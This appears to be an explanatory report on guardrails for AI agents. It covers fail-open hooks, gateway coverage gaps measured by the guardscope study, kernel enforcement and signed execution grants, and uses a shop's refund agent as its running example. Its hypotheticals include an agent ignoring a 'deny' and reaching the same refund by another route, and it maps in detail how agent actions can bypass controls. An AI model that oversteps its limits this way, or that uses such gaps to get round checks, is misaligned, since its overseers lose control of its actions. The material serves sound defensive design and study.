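- Hooks can ask a tool on an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, for a verdict. If Claude Code can't read the answer, it refuses the call, as Anthropic explains. If the tool returns an error or the server isn't connected, the call proceeds.
- On Windows, a failing command hook can block the call if the computer lacks Git Bash, a program for running Bash scripts. Once the user installs it, the same hook can start failing open.

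The last case shows how easily a change elsewhere on a computer can alter a guardrail's behaviour. Apache Magpie's guard program, *agent-guard*, allows a wider comparison because Magpie's developers connected it to ten coding agents. The rules are the same, but each runtime handles failures differently. In Codex, hook errors and timeouts do not block. In Goose, a crash of the hook blocks the command, but a missing guard engine lets it through. Junie ignores Claude Code's format for a "deny", so the guard needs a separate adapter there.

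In Grok Build 1.0.50, a missing Python script blocked the command because the failed launch ended with exit code 2, which Grok treats as a denial. Claude Code treats that code the same way, so a missing Python script would probably block the command there too. But in Anthropic's example, a missing Node.js script lets the command run unless `onFailure` is set to "block". Whether a check fails open when its script is missing may therefore depend on the script's programming language.

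For some of these agents, Magpie's developers recommend installing the guard and then trying a command it should deny. This shows that a working guard can stop a command. To see what happens when the guard is broken, a user can remove the script and try again. Anthropic suggests testing `onFailure` the same way.

### Text that has already reached the reader

Many chat applications stream a model's answer, displaying each piece of text as it arrives. Users can therefore see text before a guardrail has judged it, which is the same timing problem as the refund with the parallel guardrail. Netresearch, which develops an AI extension for the content management system TYPO3, ran into this problem when adding guardrails. Its software could hold back a complete answer and throw an exception if a guardrail denied it, but streamed answers bypassed that check.

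Netresearch's *ADR-086* (2026), a design decision record, describes the solution. The extension collects the text while passing it on, evaluates it once the stream has ended successfully, and logs a warning if a guardrail flags it. Netresearch calls this "an audit, not enforcement", since the application has already received the text and nothing can retract it. If the guardrail itself breaks, the reader keeps the answer and sees no error.

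The audit also covers only the first 50,000 bytes of an answer, so it could miss a secret near the end of a very long one. Netresearch considers the opening enough because a model that repeats a secret tends to do so near where it received it. An answer that breaks off midway apparently isn't checked, although the reader may have seen most of it.

To keep a secret out of streamed output, the software must hold each piece until a guardrail has evaluated it. Netresearch left this for later work. Claude Code's MessageDisplay hook does something similar. It receives a few completed lines at a time and can return replacement text before they appear on screen. If the hook fails, Claude Code displays the original lines. The replacement changes only the display, so the secret remains in the stored transcript.

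Netresearch also had to fix how the extension reported successful denials. On its test page, a guardrail's "deny" had produced a general server error, and the record of the run looked like a crash. A person reading the record later could not have known that the guardrail had stopped the answer.

### How the arrangements score

These designs differ most clearly in binding and match, two of the four conditions for stopping an action. The table assumes that the action reaches the check.

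| Arrangement | Binding | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK, parallel input guardrail | Fails: tools can run before the verdict | Weak: it evaluates the message, not the action |
| Agents SDK, blocking input guardrail | Holds for the start of the run | Weak, for the same reason |
| Agents SDK, output guardrail | Holds for the final answer, not for earlier tool calls | Good for the answer |
| Agents SDK, tool guardrail before the call | Holds for a returned rejection | Good: it evaluates the call's arguments |
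| Agents SDK, human approval | Holds: the call waits for an answer | Good for the call, but the facts can change during the wait |
| Claude Code, PreToolUse with default settings | Holds for a returned "deny", but most failures let the call continue | Good, unless another hook rewrites the call |
| Claude Code, PreToolUse with `onFailure` set to "block" | Holds for failures too | The same |
| Claude Code, PostToolUse or background hook | Fails: the verdict cannot stop the call | Good for review afterwards |
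| TYPO3 extension, check at the end of a stream | Fails: the reader has the text | Good for the part it keeps |

The match scores for PreToolUse need a qualification because a hook can change a call as well as judge it. Hooks for the same event run in parallel, so a policy hook can check one refund amount while another hook replaces it with a larger one. Claude Code applies its permission rules to the changed call, so a firm limit is safer in those rules than in a hook. Anthropic gives similar advice about the filters that select which shell commands a hook sees, which are only best-effort.

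Claude Code has a more direct protection in auto mode, where a classifier reviews calls in place of the user. If a hook changes a call after that review, Claude Code can deny the call. The model may then propose the changed call itself so the classifier can review it. If the model repeats the changed input exactly, Claude Code ignores any further changes from the hook, so the call that runs is the one the classifier reviewed. Some command hooks can still change shell and file-editing calls without triggering the denial.

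Shell commands make matching harder because the text of a command may not show what will run. In `$CMD push`, the shell replaces `$CMD` with the variable's value at the time the command runs. Magpie's guard refuses such commands.

The guard also has two modes for runtimes without hooks, and they differ in which program must enforce the verdict. With `--check`, the guard returns a verdict and runs nothing, so the calling script must read the exit code and skip a denied command. With `--exec`, the guard evaluates the command and, if it allows it, replaces itself with that command. The command that runs is then more likely to match the one that was checked, because no other program has to copy it correctly between the two steps. Neither mode fully binds execution to the verdict, because both fail open if the guard malfunctions. Apache Magpie's stated reason is that a fault in the guard should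 never stop the user from working.

### When a late verdict is acceptable

The main reason to let an agent keep working during a check is to reduce latency, the time the user waits. OpenAI says parallel guardrails minimise latency, and its *Examples* labels the choices in its Guardrails library "Streaming (fast)" and "Blocking (slow)". If the guardrail takes 1.4 seconds and the agent takes 2, the user gets an answer to a harmless question after 2 seconds when they run in parallel and 3.4 seconds when they run in sequence.

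OpenAI recommends parallel guardrails when lower latency matters more than avoiding "speculative work", which the application may have to throw away. This suggests that a reasonable test for each tool is whether the shop could discard everything the tool did before the verdict arrived. It could discard a draft reply, or the result of an order lookup that stays inside the runtime, and lose only the cost of running the model. It can't take back an email that a customer has received, and it may not recover a refund. Deleting a live database also fails the test unless someone has confirmed that a backup works.

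The choice can differ between parts of the agent. The shop could run its slow check of the customer's message while the agent looks up the order and drafts a reply. The refund tool would then wait for that verdict and for its own check of the amount. Customers would notice a delay only if their case reached a refund before the slow check finished.

Latency is also a weaker reason to act before a check finishes when the check is a simple rule than when it calls a second model. Magpie's guard takes a few milliseconds for commands outside its rules. Checking the shop's $500 limit takes one lookup of earlier refunds and an addition, so paying out before the result comes back would save little time.

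## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: measuring which actions a gateway checks

The comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks assumed that the action reaches the check. A guardrail's own log cannot show whether it does, because an action that bypasses the guardrail leaves no entry there. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured coverage, meaning which actions reach the check, by running the same 15 actions with several controls while a separate sensor recorded what happened on the machine. One of those controls was Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, free software that applies written policies to the actions of AI agents.

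### What the toolkit does with a tool call

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes seven packages, some of them for jobs such as giving agents cryptographic identities or shutting them down in an emergency. The package that decides about actions is Agent OS, a policy engine. It often handles calls that travel over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Microsoft notes that MCP has no built-in point at which software decides whether a particular agent may make a particular call, so the toolkit adds one. A refund request in the shop would go through four stages:

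1. Before the model receives a tool's description, the toolkit scans it for hidden instructions and for names that imitate a known tool.
2. When the model calls the refund tool, the policy engine compares the agent, the tool and the arguments with written rules. It returns "allow", "deny" or a demand for human approval.
3. If the call goes ahead, the toolkit inspects the server's response for planted instructions or leaked secrets before the model receives it.
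4. The toolkit logs the attempt and the decision. Each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain.

Microsoft supports its argument for fixed rules with a small internal test of 45 adversarial prompts. When written safety instructions were the only safeguard, more than a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

A fixed rule still has no effect unless a program enforces the verdict. In Microsoft's sample code for .NET, the developer's program sends a call to the engine for evaluation, reads the `Allowed` field in the result, and either raises an error or makes the call. If the developer left out that check, the result would be a decision-only guardrail with a full log. The sample does keep the executed call consistent with the approved one, because it sends the tool the cleaned arguments that the engine returned instead of the model's originals.

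The toolkit can also run as a gateway, a separate program that calls pass through before reaching the tool. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* places the package `agent-os-kernel` between the agent and the tool servers. The gateway stops a denied call even if the agent's program ignores the verdict.

Either way, someone has to load a policy. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the engine allows every action if it has no policy files, even though the dashboard shows the agent as "governed". By contrast, the engine denies the action if an error occurs during evaluation. A strict mode denies any action the rules do not expressly allow. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* also recommends this mode because a tool registered under an unexpected name can get past rules that match on names.

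In April 2026 the toolkit evaluated each call separately, and Microsoft listed policies for whole sequences of calls as future work. The shop's two $343 refunds would therefore both pass unless the shop's code supplied the running total.

Microsoft says the log includes the "execution outcome", but warns elsewhere that it records attempts and doesn't verify success in the outside world. Both can be true if "outcome" only means that the call returned. In Microsoft's example, a web service returns a success code with stale data, and the toolkit logs the action as allowed and executed.

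### What a gateway between agent and tools can see

A gateway in front of the shop's refund server receives the whole request, including the tool's name, the order number and the amount, so it has enough information to refuse a single refund above $500. Posta explains in *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* how agentgateway, an open-source gateway, can consult a separate policy server about each request and response. The policy server can pass a message, reject it or change it, for instance by removing a customer's address from a result. If the policy server is unreachable or returns a malformed response, agentgateway rejects the call by default.

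The toolkit defines eight points in an agent's run where a check can intervene. Agentgateway covers the four that come before and after model calls and tool calls. The other four, at start-up, user input, final answer and shutdown, need code inside the agent. Posta regards the agent's own program as an untrusted place to enforce protections.

But if the agent deletes a file on its own machine, or its code connects directly to the payment company, a gateway receives nothing to check.

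### Fifteen paths to an effect

Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which a model's output can lead to an effect and grouped them into nine families.

| Family | Paths | How the action takes place |
|---|---|---|
| In-process | 2 | The runtime's own code does the work, either purely in memory or by using files and connections directly |
| Spawned processes | 2 | The runtime starts another program, which ends with the tool call or keeps running after it |
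| Network egress | 2 | Code contacts an outside service directly, or goes through another program on the same machine |
| Remote tool server | 1 | The runtime sends a tool call over HTTP, the protocol of the web |
| Local tool server | 2 | The runtime sends a tool call to a server on the same machine |
| Nested call | 1 | A tool calls another tool server |
| Delegation | 1 | The agent hands work to another agent |
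| Deferred execution | 1 | A scheduler or background service runs the job later |
| Outside tool dispatch | 3 | An effect follows from the model's text without a tool call, or the runtime and a server exchange other kinds of request |

By their analysis, a plain gateway for HTTP tool servers is guaranteed to check only one of these paths. The runtime's own permission checks cover five, because the runtime also dispatches local tool calls and new processes. Coverage of some paths depends on the installation. For example, a gateway checks a nested call only if the first tool sends that call through the gateway.

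Five kinds of action bypass a gateway placed anywhere above the kernel, the core of the operating system, which other programs must go through to open a file, start a process or use the network. They are operations that the runtime's code performs directly, requests relayed by another local program, jobs left with a scheduler, actions by processes that keep running after their tool call ends, and requests that a tool server sends back to the runtime. Adding a second gateway would not help, because these actions would pass through neither.

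This falls well short of complete mediation, and most products operate at points where coverage is narrow. Toyoda and colleagues classified existing systems and found that gateways were the largest group. ActPlane was the only control they found that enforces a policy in the kernel.

### How the study measured coverage

The guardscope software first reads a control's source code and predicts, for each path, whether the control could check an action there, citing the relevant files as evidence. It then installs the control and tests it.

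Toyoda and colleagues tested eight placements, from no control to a control in the kernel. The workload consisted of seven tool calls and eight other actions (file writes, new processes, access to credentials and direct network connections). A real runtime carried them out from a fixed script, with no live model. Every placement therefore faced the same 15 actions, and differences in the results could not come from variation in a model's choices.

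Before measuring, the software submits one trial action that the policy must deny. The run continues only if the enforcement point refuses this action and the denial appears in the collected records. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would seem to have poor coverage. The trial would also reveal a missing policy, because the toolkit allows every action by default when it has no policy.

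A separate sensor called Tracee records activity in the kernel throughout the run, and guardscope compares its records with the control's log. Each action then gets one of three main results:

- Checked: the action crossed an enforcement point, which allowed or denied it.
- Bypassed: the action crossed neither an enforcement point nor a mechanism that blocks it.
- Prevented: a mechanism outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocked the action.

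If the records don't support any of these, the result is "indeterminate".

### What each placement checked

The toolkit's `agent-os-kernel` package served as the gateway in the main runs. The runtime was Pi, one of two that the study used.

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | None | None | All 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | HTTP tool calls | None | Local tool calls and the 8 other actions |
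| The same, with restricted network egress | HTTP tool calls | 2 direct network actions | Local tool calls and 6 others |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | All 7 tool calls | 2 direct network actions | 6 |
| Runtime's permission checks | All 7 tool calls | None | 8 |
| Runtime's permission checks plus a gateway | All 7 tool calls | None | 8 |
| Policy engine inside the runtime | All 7 tool calls, 1 of them denied | None | 8 |
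| ActPlane in the kernel | 7 other actions, 1 of them denied | None | 8, including all 7 tool calls |

When runtime checks and a gateway were combined, the two controls together evaluated every tool call, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy evaluation. This case is the most instructive because a team using both controls could easily believe it had covered everything. An auditor who had only the two logs would find a complete, consistent record of seven actions and no sign of the other eight.

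The plain gateway gave the same counts with OpenClaw, an independently written runtime, and five of the placements gave the same counts on two types of processor. This supports the view that coverage depends more on where the control is placed than on how a particular runtime works.

### Restricting network egress

The study's restriction on egress (traffic leaving a machine) blocked outgoing connections by default, so the agent's machine could reach outside services only through the gateway. Both direct network actions failed, and the kernel records confirmed the failures.

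In the shop, this would stop the agent from using its general web tool to get around a "deny". If only the gateway can reach the payment company, the agent can't use the payment company's password from its own machine. The restriction works even if the guardrail never evaluates the attempt. A refund blocked this way therefore leaves no "deny" in the guardrail's log, and the shop needs the network filter's records to learn of the attempt.

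A network filter checks where a request is going, not what it does. If the shop lets the agent's machine connect to the payment company for order lookups, the filter will also let refunds through. Another program on that machine with its own network access could also relay the agent's request. Six actions still got through because the filter doesn't block actions that stay on the machine, such as deleting files.

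None of the eight placements combined the runtime's own checks with restricted egress. Judging by the separate results, that combination would cut the bypassed actions from eight to six. Microsoft describes the toolkit as application-layer software that doesn't isolate the operating system, and advises users to put containers and network policies around it.

### What the kernel can see and what it cannot

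*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves enforcement into the kernel because checks on tool calls miss indirect effects. For example, an agent can write a script in one tool call and run it in another. If the forbidden step is in the script, the second call may contain only a harmless file name, but the step still has to go through the kernel.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with 190 recorded sequences of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three systems that judged tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. Those three did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none where the forbidden effect came through a file that looked harmless. They were testing their own system, and a language model judged the final outcomes, with people reviewing a sample.

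The same control, ActPlane, missed all seven tool calls in guardscope. It attaches its checks, known as hooks, to chosen kernel operations and guarantees only that it will evaluate events that reach a configured hook. Toyoda and colleagues had calculated that a control in the kernel could check at most 13 of the 15 paths for certain, and ActPlane checked far fewer. It also missed one network action that used UDP, probably because its network hook watches for connections and UDP can send data without first opening one.

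ActPlane made only one denial in that run, killing a new process as it started. It can either block an operation before the kernel performs it or kill the process immediately afterwards. Killing the process works well enough against a program that needs time to do damage, but it would be too late to stop a file deletion, which happens in one step.

The kernel's records cover more actions than a gateway's, but with less detail about each one. When the agent connects to the payment company's address, the kernel's records don't include the tool's name, the customer or the amount. A kernel control could block all connections to that address, but it could not enforce a $500 limit. A gateway can read the amount, but only in the calls that reach it. The kernel's records also mix the agent's activity with that of every other program on the machine.

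The kernel has no information about what an action means, so it can't explain a refusal. This also affects how the agent responds. When Zheng and colleagues made ActPlane return a refusal without a reason, the agent complied after only 31.4% of detected violations. It complied after 97.7% when the refusal included a written reason, such as an instruction to run the tests first. The person or agent that wrote the rule supplied the reason.

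Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, such as the runtime's own checks and kernel monitoring. Kernel monitoring entirely misses only one path, a tool that works purely in memory, which the runtime's checks cover. This gap hardly matters for a shop worried about refunds, because work that never leaves memory can't move money.

Speed is a minor obstacle to such a combination. ActPlane slowed agent work by 1.9% and a heavier software-building task by up to 8.4%. Installation may be a bigger obstacle. ActPlane failed to load on two of the Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so they had to keep the test machine on a version that worked.

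### When a denial counts

Toyoda and colleagues write that "decision records are claims". For each denied action, guardscope therefore searches the kernel records for the trace the action would have left, such as a write to a particular file. It treats the denial as effective if the trace is missing and reports that the denial failed if the trace is there.

This test would distinguish the shop's two runtimes, even though their guardrail logs are identical, because only the runtime that ignored the "deny" would contact the payment company afterwards.

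A missing trace proves that an action didn't happen only if the sensor was working and would have recorded it. The study therefore requires a health report from the sensor for every run, and no control under test can choose or alter the sensor. The test actions also have targets fixed in advance, so the software can look for a specific file or address. A live shop has no list of expected targets, and many harmless order lookups may go to the same address as a refund. Even a perfect kernel record would cover only activity on the machine, not entries in the payment company's ledger.

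The software can also run without the sensor. It then performs the same steps and produces the same kinds of results, but labels each one "self-reported and unverified" because no independent source could have revealed a failed denial or an action that bypassed the control. The label describes where a result came from, not whether it is correct, so it applies even though the figures might exactly match those from a verified run.

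### Which results rest on measurement

The workload exercised only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, one kind of local tool call, direct operations by the runtime's code, and direct network connections. The findings on the other 11, including four of the five that no placement above the kernel covers, come from analysis. Toyoda and colleagues developed the list of paths in discussion with two language models, so the list may be incomplete.

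Some of the study's classification is open to dispute. It gives Claude Code's file-editing tools as an example of direct operations, which it says the runtime's checks miss. But Claude Code can run a PreToolUse hook before such a call, so a user can check the request, though not the file operation that follows. The process results also don't apply to every process. The test actions that started processes bypassed the runtime's checks, but according to the study's analysis, those checks do cover a process that the runtime starts through a tool call.

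The claim that combining controls above the kernel adds no coverage also seems inconsistent. The study's table lists nested calls as conditional behind a gateway, but as bypassed when the same gateway works alongside the runtime's checks. Adding a check shouldn't stop the gateway from evaluating the call. This inconsistency doesn't affect the five paths that escape both controls.

A script chose the actions, so the study doesn't show how often a real agent would act outside the tool-call route. The count of eight bypassed actions out of 15 depends on the scripted workload. An agent that only looks up orders and requests refunds might produce none, while an agent with a shell could produce many more.

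The gateway can also check an action and make the wrong decision. A policy that denied the trial action and allowed everything else would pass the readiness test and get the same coverage figures as a careful policy.

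## Execution grants: making the executor refuse without a valid decision

So far, the guardrail could block the shop's $686 refund only if some program obeyed it. The shop can remove this dependence, and still keep the decision separate from the payment, by giving its password for the payment company to a separate program, the executor. The executor refuses every refund request that arrives without an execution grant, which is a short-lived, signed permission from the decision point for one particular action. The decision point issues no grant after a "deny", so a runtime that ignores the verdict can't get the executor to send the refund.

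The idea is older than AI agents. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on capability systems, where a program can use a resource only by presenting a protected token that names the resource and the permitted operations. Brokers apply a similar principle when they enforce pre-trade limits outside the trading program.

### Who holds the password

The arrangement works only if the agent and its runtime have no credentials of their own. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) keeps the credentials in an "action connector", which must get current permission from a controller before each consequential call. In *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), the system issues a credential only after it has permitted an action, and the credential works only for that action. The shop could use this second option only if its payment company offered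 credentials valid for a single refund of $686. Otherwise, it needs a connector that guards an ordinary credential.

A check inside the agent's own program gives less protection. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) patches the libraries agents use to call models, then suspends each tool call until a gateway returns a verdict. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite that Yuan and colleagues assembled. But the tool that carries out the call does not require proof of the verdict, and they say that AEGIS does not defend against calls made outside the patched libraries.

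Fatmi calls Faramesh "non-bypassable", but he explicitly assumes that the programs carrying out actions obey its decisions. The shop has to make that true by removing every other copy of the password. Wu and colleagues make this requirement more explicit in a conformance profile, a list of requirements that a product must meet to claim a given level. A product at level 0 returns a verdict, and one at level 1 ties the verdict to an exact action. Executors don't have to demand a grant until level 2, so a decision-only guardrail can reach level 1 at most.

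### What a grant contains

The three proposals use different names and formats, but together they suggest the following contents. The values for the refund are invented.

| Content | Value for the refund | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the action and its arguments | Refund $686.00 on order 2291 to the original card | The agent uses the grant for a larger refund or another customer |
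| Requester | The shop's refund agent | A different agent uses the grant |
| Policy version | Refund policy, version 12 | The refund goes out under a rule that the shop has since tightened |
| Relevant state | Refund record of order 2291, version 3, nothing refunded | The shop pays a customer who already has the money |
| Expiry | 10:15 | A forgotten grant remains usable for weeks |
| Single use | A serial number marked "unused" | The agent sends the same refund twice |

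A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different one. Equivalent tool calls can therefore have different hashes, because a model may write the amount as 686 in one call and 686.00 in the next, or put the order number first. To prevent this, Faramesh converts each proposal to a canonical form before hashing it, with fixed field names, a fixed field order and explicit defaults. It also discards the model's stated reason for the action.

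In Fatmi's example, three versions of an email request produce the same hash, although one has its fields in a different order and another has an extra space at the end of the message. The designer must decide which differences are harmless. An extra space rarely matters in an email but would matter in a password. If the hashed form omitted the currency, a grant for 686 dollars would also cover 686 pounds. Wu and colleagues require the form to include every field that can affect the operation, but they concede that no schema can guarantee this for unknown effects. They also refuse grants for open-ended actions such as "refund up to $700", so someone must settle every value before the decision.

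### From approval to grant

When Faramesh evaluates an action, it returns "permit", "defer" or "deny". "Defer" suspends the action, for instance until a supervisor reviews it. The action does not run if the policy is missing, the evaluation times out or the decision software crashes.

When a supervisor approves a deferred action, Faramesh adds the approval to the recorded state and evaluates the action again instead of releasing it directly. Bhadane and colleagues also separate an approval, which is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, from an allowance, which is the controller's permission to proceed. The approval can then stay in the record as an accurate account of the supervisor's decision, even after the permission based on it has lapsed.

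Wu and colleagues use the example of a transfer of 7,500 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. A root policy sets a maximum of 10,000, and an operational policy lowers it to 9,000. The operational policy can only add restrictions to the root policy, so a careless change to everyday rules can't raise the limit above 10,000. The policies also require evidence that the recipient is on an approved list, that the account has enough money and that enough people have approved. If any of this evidence is missing, expired, contradictory or of unknown status, the decision is "deny".

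After an "allow", the system first writes a contract that records the decision and the conditions for using it. The contract gives no authority by itself. A separate step issues the grant, so an "allow" copied from a log can't serve as permission to pay.

### What the executor checks

When a refund request and its grant arrive, the executor should go through these steps, which largely follow the conditions set by Wu and colleagues:

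1. Verify the decision point's signature and confirm that the decision was "allow".
2. Confirm that the grant is unused and that nobody has revoked it.
3. Compute the hash of the request it is about to send, and compare the hash and the requester with those in the grant.
4. Confirm that the policy version in the grant is still in force.
5. Confirm that the grant has not expired.
6. Compare the current state of the order with the state in the grant, and confirm that the required evidence is still valid.
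7. Mark the grant as used and send the refund, in a way that lets no relevant change occur after the checks and before the payment.

The order of the first six steps is mostly for convenience, since the executor refuses the request if any of them fails. In the third step, the executor has to compute the hash itself. If it accepted a hash from the runtime, the runtime could attach the hash of an approved $68.60 refund to a request for $686.

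Wu and colleagues require exactly the same policy version, even if the new policy would permit the same refund. Correcting a typo in the policy would therefore invalidate every outstanding grant. This is inconvenient, but the executor never has to judge whether a policy change matters.

### A refund approved at 10:00 and sent at 10:07

Suppose the supervisor approves the $686 refund at 10:00, and the decision point issues the grant in the table. At 10:05 the customer calls, and a clerk who doesn't know about the agent refunds the $686 by hand. The order's refund record moves from version 3 to version 4. At 10:07 the agent finishes another task and asks the executor to send its refund.

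The signature is genuine, and the grant is unused because the clerk's refund didn't use it. The amount, order, requester and policy version match, and the grant has eight minutes left. The sixth check fails because the grant specifies version 3 of the refund record, but the current version is 4. The executor refuses, and the decision point has to evaluate the refund again with the clerk's payment included.

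Every other check would have passed, so without this one the executor would have sent the refund and the customer would have received $1,372 for a $686 coffee machine. A shorter expiry might have prevented the payment by luck, but not if the clerk had acted at 10:01 and the agent at 10:02.

Running the shop's policy again at 10:07 wouldn't necessarily help either, because the refund already has the supervisor's approval that the policy requires. The second evaluation would catch the mistake only if somebody had also written a rule against refunding more than the customer paid. Bhadane and colleagues use an easier example, in which an agent approves an insurance claim at $4,800 under a $5,000 limit and a new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. They acknowledge that checking the limit again before payment would catch this change.

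A check on the order of steps would miss the double refund too. American Express's *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a design for a control layer that blocks a transfer if the agent has skipped identity verification, account validation or approval. The post gives no test results. In the refund case, the agent skipped no steps and the supervisor's approval came at the right point in the workflow, but the facts behind the approval changed afterwards.

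A version number lets the executor detect changes that it could miss by comparing only the amount refunded so far. Suppose the clerk notices the mistake and cancels the manual refund at 10:06. The total returns to zero, as it was at 10:00, but the record is now at version 5. Under the rule that Bhadane and colleagues propose, a relevant change makes the old permission stale for good, even if the earlier value returns. The executor then needs a new decision, which seems reasonable when someone has just issued and cancelled a refund on the order.

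### Choosing the relevant state

The shop must also decide how much of its data the version number covers. If it covered the whole payment ledger, every sale to any customer would invalidate every outstanding grant. Bhadane and colleagues avoid this by recording the facts and rules that the decision used, which they call a "read set", and invalidating the grant only when one of them changes.

They compared the two approaches on five scripted cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events after the permission. Tracking the whole state caused 74 repeat decisions and five needless invalidations, while tracking the read set caused none. However, they had listed the relevant facts by hand. If the shop's developers forgot that clerks can issue refunds and left the refund record out of the read set, the executor's check at 10:07 would still pass.

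The executor also has to receive the change before it acts. If clerks' refunds reached its records only in a nightly update, those records would still show version 3 at 10:07. Bhadane and colleagues prove that a permission is current at dispatch, but the proof assumes that every relevant event is already in the log.

### The gap between checking and paying

Even an up-to-date record leaves a small gap. The executor could find version 3, and the clerk could issue the manual refund a tenth of a second later, while the executor's request is on its way to the payment company. Wu and colleagues rule out checking the state and then paying in a separate step that other events can interrupt. Running the checks, marking the grant and making the payment must behave as a single step.

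The payment company could provide this by accepting a conditional request, such as "post this refund only if the order's refund record is still at version 3". If it doesn't accept such requests, the shop could lock the order while the executor works, as long as the clerk's software respects the lock. Fatmi concedes that eliminating all such gaps would require locking all the shared state, which he considers incompatible with letting other work continue.

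A lost reply causes a different problem. If the executor sends the refund and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the customer has the money, and if it tries again, it may pay twice. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the payment company recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Bhadane and colleagues include such keys, and say that if a service can't prevent duplicates, the shop will discover them only when it reconciles its accounts. The key wouldn't prevent the double refund at 10:07, because the clerk's refund is a separate request.

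An executor that can't mark the grant as used and send the request in a single step should mark the grant first. A crash between the two might then leave a customer waiting for an approved refund, but it can't leave the grant usable after the refund has been paid. A used grant therefore doesn't prove that the customer received the refund. To confirm that, the shop needs the ledger or a receipt issued after the action.

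### What the tests covered

All three papers tested their designs with scripted or synthetic requests, not a live agent. A script can send the same requests as an agent, so these tests are still good evidence of whether an executor refuses a bad request. They are weaker evidence of how often grants would delay legitimate work and what an agent would try after a refusal.

Fatmi ran Faramesh on one Apple M1 computer with an executor built for the test. He made 10,000 attempts each to call tools directly, to reach them through a different software library, and to reuse an old permission for a new action. None succeeded, nor did any of 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy. Faramesh also denied or deferred the action in all 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop. When 64 concurrent workers sent a million copies of one request, no action ran twice.

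Fatmi also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which doesn't fit these results. He defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permission, so the figure would mean that about 7 attempts in 10,000 ran without one. He attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, so he may have counted failed attempts as executions, but he doesn't reconcile the figure with the zeros.

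Faramesh also identifies a used action by its hash. If a customer is owed two separate $20 refunds on the same order, both can have the same hash, and the second fails unless the policy allows repeats. In the profile by Wu and colleagues, each grant has its own identity, so the decision point can issue another grant for an identical refund.

The tests used a Python program that kept everything in memory and handled one type of financial transfer. All 34 fixed test cases produced the expected decision and reason, and all 15 checks of the grant's life cycle passed. In each of 100 trials, the program received 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, it received a request to use a grant and a request to revoke it at the same time, and no payment occurred after a revocation.

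These races are the most informative part because they target the step where a simple check-then-pay design fails. But the simulated payment ran in the same program as the grant and under the same lock. A real payment company is outside that lock, so the result shows that the rules work together, but not that a shop could apply them across two organisations.

Bhadane and colleagues wrote 42 cases, 27 with a failure and 15 without. They replayed each case under their own design and under a simpler one that makes one decision and never revisits it.

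| Measure | Decides once | Rechecks before dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals found to be stale, of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Harmful effects, of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 (65.2%) | 1 (4.3%) |
| Actions sent to a person, of 43 proposed | 5 (11.6%) | 14 (32.6%) |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily, of 15 | 0 | 1 |

Their design held back 14 of the 15 stale actions. The remaining action was valid when the connector sent it, but the case changed before its external effect was complete, so the system had to compensate for it.

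The comparison is lopsided, as the paper acknowledges, because the simpler design had no way to detect stale approvals. A system that rechecked its policy before each action would probably have caught many of them. The rise in cases sent to a person is more useful to a team considering grants, although a share measured on 43 scripted actions can't predict a real workload.

### What grants cost to run

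The shop has to protect the key that the decision point uses to sign grants. An agent that could read this key could forge grants that would pass the signature check. The executor needs only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. The shop also needs a reliable record of which grants are unused. If it runs two executors with separate records, an agent could use the same grant once at each.

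The added computing time is small. Faramesh took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to convert, evaluate and record an action, and 95% of decisions took less than 9.61 milliseconds. These figures come from one machine, so they leave out a network trip to a separate decision point and any wait for a locked order. Yuan and colleagues included a local web request in their measurements of AEGIS, and 95% of its checks took less than 14.7 milliseconds. Waiting for a supervisor takes far longer, and AEGIS suspends the agent for up to five minutes during that wait.

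Refusal by default also means that a broken decision point stops every refund. Apache Magpie's developers made the opposite choice, so their guard lets actions through when it fails. A shop is probably better off going a morning without automated refunds than issuing them unchecked, but a hospital or a power company might have actions that can't wait.

Many services can't check a grant. The shop can't change the payment company's software, so it has to put its own executor in front of it and make sure only the executor has the password. This is harder with an old program that has the password built in, or a website the agent uses through a browser where a clerk is already logged in. The executor must also send exactly what the grant allows. If it confuses dollars with cents, it could pay out $68,600 on a valid grant for $686.

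### A second route to the same money

A grant protects only the routes that require one. Bhadane and colleagues exclude from their guarantee direct database edits, other payment systems and manual overrides, which bypass their controller. The network restrictions that Toyoda and colleagues tested can close only some of these routes.

The clerk's refund at 10:05 needed no grant, so it went by a second route. That route is harmless while only clerks can use it, but an agent with a browser tool and access to the clerks' refund page can issue the $686 there after a "deny". The shop could detect this by comparing the payment ledger with the list of used grants. Any refund without a matching grant came by another route, although most of these would be ordinary work by clerks.

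The shop could also send the clerks' refunds through the executor. An agent could then not use the refund page to issue a refund without a grant. The executor would record the 10:05 refund as soon as it happened, and it could process the two requests one at a time, finishing the check and payment for one before starting the other. However, the clerks could not issue refunds while the decision point was down.

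## Experiments on how often agents misreport what they did

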